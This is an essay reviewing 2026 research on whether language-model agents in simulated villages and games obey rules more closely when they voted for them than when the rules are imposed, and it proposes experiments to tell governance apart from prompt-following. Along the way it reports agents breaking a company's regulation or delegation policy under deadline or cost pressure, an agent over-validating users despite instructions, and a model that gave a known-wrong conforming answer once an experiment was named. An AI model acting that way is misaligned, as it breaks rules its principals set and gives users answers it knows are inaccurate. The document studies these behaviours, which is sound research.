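None of these experiments compares how agents follow the same rule when they adopt it and when it is imposed on them. *Project Sid* comes closest, because its villagers lived under an imposed 20% tax before they adopted a different one. In the anti-tax run that the researchers describe in detail, average payments matched the required rate under both taxes, so there is no sign that adopting a tax made the villagers more obedient. But the adopted rate was lower, and therefore easier to pay.

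An adopted rule can also be so weak that obeying it means little. One deliberating group in the study by Niranjani and colleagues set its minimum contribution at 1% of a player's wealth. A player with 300 tokens would owe only 3, and so could obey the rule while free riding almost completely.

### The nearest comparisons from 2026

As of December 2026, no study appears to have compared how well language-model agents obey a rule they adopted by vote with how well they obey the same rule when it is imposed on them.

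The closest study is a public goods game by Seyedin and colleagues, in which a manager can punish and reward the other players. In some groups the experimenters appoint a permanent manager, in others the agents elect one every five rounds, and in others the job rotates. When all the players ran on the same model, they never replaced the first manager they elected, so elected and appointed managers differed mainly in how they got the job.

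Averaged across the six models, agents earned 302 tokens each under an appointed manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 when the job rotated. These results don't show that agents cooperate better with a manager they chose. But cooperation had little room to improve, because conversation alone had already raised the share of turns with some contribution to 92%. Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, had the most room to improve, and its agents earned 227 tokens under an appointed manager and 230 under an elected one. With five trials per condition, such small gaps are weak evidence of a difference. Managers also decide whom to punish as the game goes on, so the experiment compares managers rather than the same fixed rule under each condition.

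*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for social behaviour, includes a task that could provide the missing comparison. Five agents vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 units and on how much one unit of punishment takes from its target, which can be zero. They then contribute from 0 to 10 units, and the program records their compliance. The majority always sets the rule in this task, but researchers could assign the same minimums to other groups at random and compare compliance. Groups with a minimum but no effective punishment would be especially informative, because fear of sanctions couldn't explain why their members obeyed.

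### Why an agent might obey

The simplest explanation for agents obeying rules they adopted is that language models follow instructions, including ones nobody voted on. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) put agents under growing pressure to delegate work in ways that violated a policy. Without an institution, violations rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. When a constitution was imposed through the prompt, there were none in 384 episodes. If a voted rule also led to no violations, that wouldn't show that voting helped, because the imposed constitution had already prevented them.

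Agents don't obey every rule in their prompts. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave 12 models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included an instruction to watch costs and an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest overall. When the regulation used the word "requires" and the prompt mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. Across all the wordings and penalties, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

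An employee's urgent deadline was enough to reduce compliance to 9% or less in every model when the regulation was worded neutrally and carried a small fine. In these cases, the assistant broke one instruction to satisfy another. "It followed its prompt" can therefore explain both obedience and disobedience, unless the explanation also predicts which instruction the assistant will follow.

Compliance may also depend on the type of rule. The agent in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) largely kept to rules that a reader could check by counting, such as a two-sentence limit, which 72% of its replies met. It was also instructed not to be overly agreeable, but it validated users in 51.7% of its turns. If agents in simulated towns behave similarly, they should follow a 20% tax more closely than an article on civic duty, regardless of who adopted the rules.

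The threat of a penalty explains some obedience, but a penalty can also reduce it. When Okamoto and colleagues added a small, unlikely fine to the firmly worded regulation, seven of the 12 models complied less. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. The researchers compare the lower compliance with a study of daycare centres, where parents arrived late more often after a fine made lateness something they could pay for. News that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. In all these cases, however, the employer would pay the fine, not the agent.

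Punishment by other agents has worked less well. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine models. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most, but this could be because lower contributions gave agents more reason to punish. Removing the punishment partway through a run would test more directly whether agents comply out of fear. *PAVE* (2026) notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement stops.

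An agent may also follow a rule out of self-interest without fearing any penalty, such as keeping to a catch limit because it wants fish next month. What counts as its interest depends on the prompt and on how the model responds to it. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents instructed to maximise final earnings contributed almost nothing to a public good. Seyedin and colleagues gave their agents a similar goal, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed about half their tokens even without a manager or conversation.

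If agents contribute nothing or everything under an imposed rule, an experiment may not be able to detect whether voting on the rule makes a difference. The students under an imposed fine cooperated half the time, so there was room for a voted fine to increase cooperation.

Commitment to a collective decision is the explanation with the least evidence. It predicts that agents will follow a rule more closely when they have adopted it themselves, even if the penalties, payoffs and wording stay the same. Researchers can test this more cleanly with agents than with students, because they can save a simulated village just after a vote and run two copies of it. Agents in one copy learn that their vote has adopted a levy, while those in the other learn that an administrator has ignored the vote and imposed the same levy. Both copies start with identical personas, memories and votes, which removes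 the selection problem.

If the effect were as big as it was among the students (82% compared with 58%), and the researchers counted one supporter of the levy per village, the experiment would need nearly 60 separate villages in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Matching the copies might reduce that number. *Project Sid* had eight runs per condition.

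## Governance or prompt-following?

Suppose researchers run the two copies of the saved village, and the villagers deposit as much in the chest under the imposed levy as under the one they adopted. A sceptic would say that the vote had no effect. By the fifth day, each villager's prompt contains the levy, a persona with opinions and a reminder that payment is due. If a language model would return the same deposit when given those three passages in a single call, with no village or debate, then the deposit can be explained without an institution.

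Several earlier results are open to this objection. The Minecraft constitution ended up with the tax range from an influencer's persona, *Democracy-in-Silico* put a charter in the prompts and then counted the phrases it discouraged, and short notes swung the expulsion ballots in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

People also obey institutions by reading. Drivers learn the speed limit from a sign, and most taxpayers know tax law only through the form they fill in, but parliament still governs them. The question is whether the collective process makes a difference. It could determine what the text says, so that villages with different experiences adopt different levies. It could also make agents more likely to follow the same text because they know the others agreed to it.

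Everything an agent knows, including its memory of the vote, reaches the model as text. "Prompt-following" is therefore a useful explanation only when it identifies a particular instruction or cue and predicts what will happen without that instruction or cue.

Some evidence suggests that institutions matter beyond personas and instructions. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only the rules of a simulated market changed its efficiency, its prices and how traders divided the gains. However, market rules also determine who can trade with whom, so some of the change could be mechanical. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that their opponents were human, AI, mixed or unknown, and five of six models cooperated 96–100% of the time whatever they were told. They conclude that institutional structure, not beliefs about opponents, drives behaviour. But cooperation was already so high that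 a cue encouraging it could hardly have raised it further.

### The audit of 576 simulations

In November 2026, Huxiu described *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, version dated September 2026), a large review that found serious flaws in social simulations with language models. The review searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026 and found 2,575 records. Three language models screened these by majority vote, which matched the human decision on 97 of 100 sampled records. This left 350 papers containing 576 simulations, which the review checked against six principles.

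| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't steer agents towards the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models can't identify the experiment from its instructions | 37.7% |
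| Realism | Researchers compare the results with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations met all six. The percentages leave out simulations with missing information, so the true rates are probably lower.

To test for unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the study was about. The models identified its purpose in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 91% for public goods and shared-resource games, 63% for studies of how norms and institutions emerge, 44% for group deliberation and 25% for open-ended societies, of which there were only ten. However, agents in a simulation aren't usually asked this question, and a model that can answer it may not use that knowledge while playing.

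An earlier check of 39 papers with older models gave a recognition rate of 50.8%. The researchers attribute the rise to more capable models, but the two checks also covered different sets of papers.

The other headline figure, 50.6%, is less reliable. It is the average share of prompt sets that the same six models flagged as containing unnecessary steering. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27% and GPT-5.6 Terra 72%. The six models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the models often treated ordinary personality traits as steering. The abstract describes the flagged prompts as containing constraints that "pre-determined the outcome", but the models had only judged whether the wording could push agents towards it.

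The researchers then re-ran five published experiments with the flaws removed:

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents believing the story fell from 56% to 33% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Messages drifted from the original faster |
| Social balance | Hid who was friends with whom and gave agents personalities | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
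| Herd effect | Replaced a count of other agents' answers with a conversation | Agents switched to the group's answer less often |
| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents still gathered far more friends than the rest |

Only the network pattern remained intact. The researchers write that the other behaviours often vanished or reversed, but in most of their figures the behaviours only weakened. The telephone game came closest to a reversal. The original study reported that agents copied messages faithfully, but without the instruction, messages drifted about as fast as when agents were told to be inaccurate.

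The fake-news and telephone results are good evidence of prompt-following because the researchers changed only an instruction, although both results come from an old model, GPT-3.5. The social-balance result is harder to interpret. Agents in the original version often cited social balance theory in their reasoning, which suggests that they were acting it out. But hiding the friendships also removed information that agents needed to form balanced groups.

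None of the five re-runs involved a vote on a law. The principles also apply mainly to claims about human society, and the researchers exempt studies that only examine how groups of machines behave. A company that wants its agents to govern themselves can ignore the realism principle, since the agents don't need to resemble people. Steering still matters, because agents that cooperate on instruction may stop when the instruction is removed.

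### Famous experiments and familiar democracies

Training data can lead a model to produce an expected result in several ways. The model may repeat a published finding from that data. It may also give the result the researcher seems to want. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise this second risk in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* and compare it to people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

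A model can also produce the expected result without recognising that it is in an experiment, by continuing a familiar scene in the usual way. Its training text contains many town meetings in which somebody complains about taxes, the majority wins and the losers accept the result. When a prompt describes a village and its constitution and asks what should change, the model can follow that pattern. This is probably the bigger problem for voting experiments, because hiding the study's purpose doesn't solve it and the unawareness test wouldn't detect it.

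*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested two Llama models and gpt-oss-120B on a version of Asch's conformity test. All three answered correctly despite the group's wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the Llama models still answered correctly, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform. In some responses it stated the right answer and then gave the group's answer instead. A researcher who had tested only the prompt that named the experiment might have attributed this conformity to social pressure among agents.

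Researchers dispute whether this kind of knowledge explains results in unlabelled games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) challenged the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, in which agents settle on a shared letter. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most could identify a coordination game and knew that the best move after a match was to repeat it, and many predicted that the players would converge. Agents' behaviour would look the same whether they discovered a convention or repeated what they had read about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, but admit that it is hard to keep such a game relevant to human behaviour.

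The original researchers' *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes the data-leakage explanation. When the researchers asked models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one, so they weren't recalling studies of large populations. If agents had just kept repeating their first successful letter, they wouldn't have reached agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. Committed minorities also overturned the consensus in many of the groups, which couldn't have happened if agents were following a script that ends in consensus.

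The reply is convincing about the reversals and the groups' unexpected preference for certain letters, but weaker on convergence itself, which both explanations predict. Other games also suggest that models don't simply reproduce famous findings. In Teo's, for example, the option to punish didn't raise contributions as it does among people. In a governance experiment, a surprising result is therefore more informative than an orderly one, such as a village adopting a moderate tax and paying it, because almost any model would write that outcome.

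### How much a simulation can support

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. They list *Project Sid* among the studies that argue from a general resemblance to human behaviour without rigorous benchmarks. They argue that researchers should validate the mechanism a model is meant to explain. Realistic small talk between simulated villagers would not show whether their tax vote works like a real one.

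Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful. They list five problems with simulating people: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please, humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike reasoning, and poor performance in new situations. They think all five can be addressed and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Their best evidence is a test on 70 US survey experiments, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects after adjustment for measurement error, compared with 84% for lay people. They recommend registering predictions before anyone collects the human data, so that the results can't be in the model's training data.

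This is impressive, but the test measured how separate individuals respond to a treatment. Simulating a town also requires getting the interactions between individuals right, and no data exist on how ten people would govern the town in Emergence World.

Both positions allow exploratory work and demand stronger evidence for anything else, so they conflict less than they seem to. Much of the research from 2026 is about how much stronger that evidence should be. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) separates exploratory probes, causal claims and policy advice, and calls for more robustness checks at each step. By that standard, a single run of a simulated town can suggest an idea, but Srinivasan and Patapati's conclusion that institutional design can align a society of agents would need the most checks.

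*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), by the same group, shows why. Two GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a persona that described them as strategic and set on maximising their payoff. They cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was a descriptive bullet list. Against four fixed strategies, the same format change shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points, so the agents' reactions to each other seem to have magnified the effect. Changing the persona's format shifted DeepSeek's cooperation by at most 7.7 points.

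Wording doesn't always matter this much. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that paraphrasing its instructions changed a measure of similarity to human participants by at most 8.8 points. Changing how the agent was described moved it by more than 32. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) tests norms in public goods games under several prompt formulations. With the standard prompt, its full set of norm-forming mechanisms raised contributions in all four models, but the effect was statistically clear in only two.

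*Too Human to Model* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers can hardly isolate causes when prompts, personas and memory produce the behaviour. That seems too strong for voting experiments, because an experimenter can change a simulated village's ballot, count or written law without changing the personas.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The six tests below change one part of the process at a time. No published experiment appears to have run the full set.

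| Test | Prediction if agents only follow the prompt | Prediction if the collective process adds something |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo constitution: agents read the levy with an invented record of a vote | Payments match those after a real vote | Payments are higher after a real vote, or last longer when paying becomes costly |
| Contradictory law: the constitution contains the rate that lost | Agents pay the written rate | Payments move towards the winning rate, or agents try to repeal the law |
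| Withheld result: agents vote but never learn the outcome | Payments stay at the old rate | Agents whom the debate persuaded change what they pay |
| Reworded prompts | The gap between villages with and without a vote depends on the wording | The gap survives most wordings |
| Unfamiliar institution | Agents fall back on habits such as simple majority rule | Agents learn the new rule and adapt their behaviour to it |
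| Influencers barred from the agenda | The law stops moving towards their position | The law still moves, because they persuaded voters |

The placebo test needs a comparison village where agents read the levy with no account of its history. If both the real vote and the invented one raise payments above that village's level, agents respond to being told that the village adopted the rule, but a designer could get the same effect by lying to them. The same may be true of people, since the students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment had no evidence that their votes had counted other than the computer's report.

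Withholding the result of the vote gives clear evidence only if the agents' payments change. If they don't, the agents may be following the text, or they may be waiting for an official result, as sensible citizens would. The Minecraft villagers seem to have kept paying the old rate until the new text arrived, which fits either explanation.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* offers a method for varying how a rule is worded. The researchers write each rule in many ways, draw one wording for each run, and compare the run with a baseline that has the same model and background prompts but no rule. A study of voting could do the same with the statement "the village adopted this levy". We would expect some change in the overall level of payment whether the agents were responding to governance or just following the prompt, so the study has to measure the difference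 between conditions.

An experimenter could give agents an unfamiliar institution, such as a rule that every law expires after five days unless someone who voted against it asks to keep it. Few constitutions in the training data probably contain such a rule. If agents understood it, a law's supporters would start trying to win over its opponents around day four. If they ignored the rule, they might be copying familiar political behaviour or might have misunderstood it, so the experimenter should first check that they can explain it.

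Barring influencers from the agenda is most useful as a test when paired with the reverse test, in which they submit feedback but can't speak to anyone. If influencers change the law only in the reverse test, they are doing so through the ballot and not by persuading other agents.

The contradictory law is the easiest test to work through with numbers. Ten villagers with 50 coins each vote by secret ballot between a 10% levy and a 20% levy. The program then randomly picks one rate to announce as the winner and, separately, one to write into the constitution. Picking at random avoids the selection problem. If everyone pays in full, the levy raises 50 coins at the lower rate and 100 at the higher one.

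Suppose villages deposit 84% of what they owe when the announcement and the constitution agree. If agents follow only the constitution, the chest should receive 42 coins whenever the text says 10% and 84 whenever it says 20%, whatever the announcement. If they follow only the announced vote, it should receive 42 coins whenever 10% won and 84 whenever 20% won. A real result would probably fall in between, as in these invented averages:

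| | Constitution says 10% | Constitution says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Announced winner is 10% | 42 coins | 66 coins |
| Announced winner is 20% | 50 coins | 84 coins |

Raising the written rate adds 24 coins in the top row and 34 in the bottom row, an average of 29. Changing the announced winner adds 8 coins in the left column and 18 in the right, an average of 13. The written rate would account for about two thirds of the total difference of 42 coins, and the announced winner for the rest. If the totals of similar villages had a standard deviation of 15 coins, the experiment would need about 11 villages in each of the four cells, or 44 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the 13-coin effect.

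The agents may still be responding to the announcement, which is one more sentence in the prompt, rather than to having voted. The researchers could test this by adding villages where agents read the same announcement without having held a ballot. If the announced winner made the same 13-coin difference there, the announcement alone would explain the difference.
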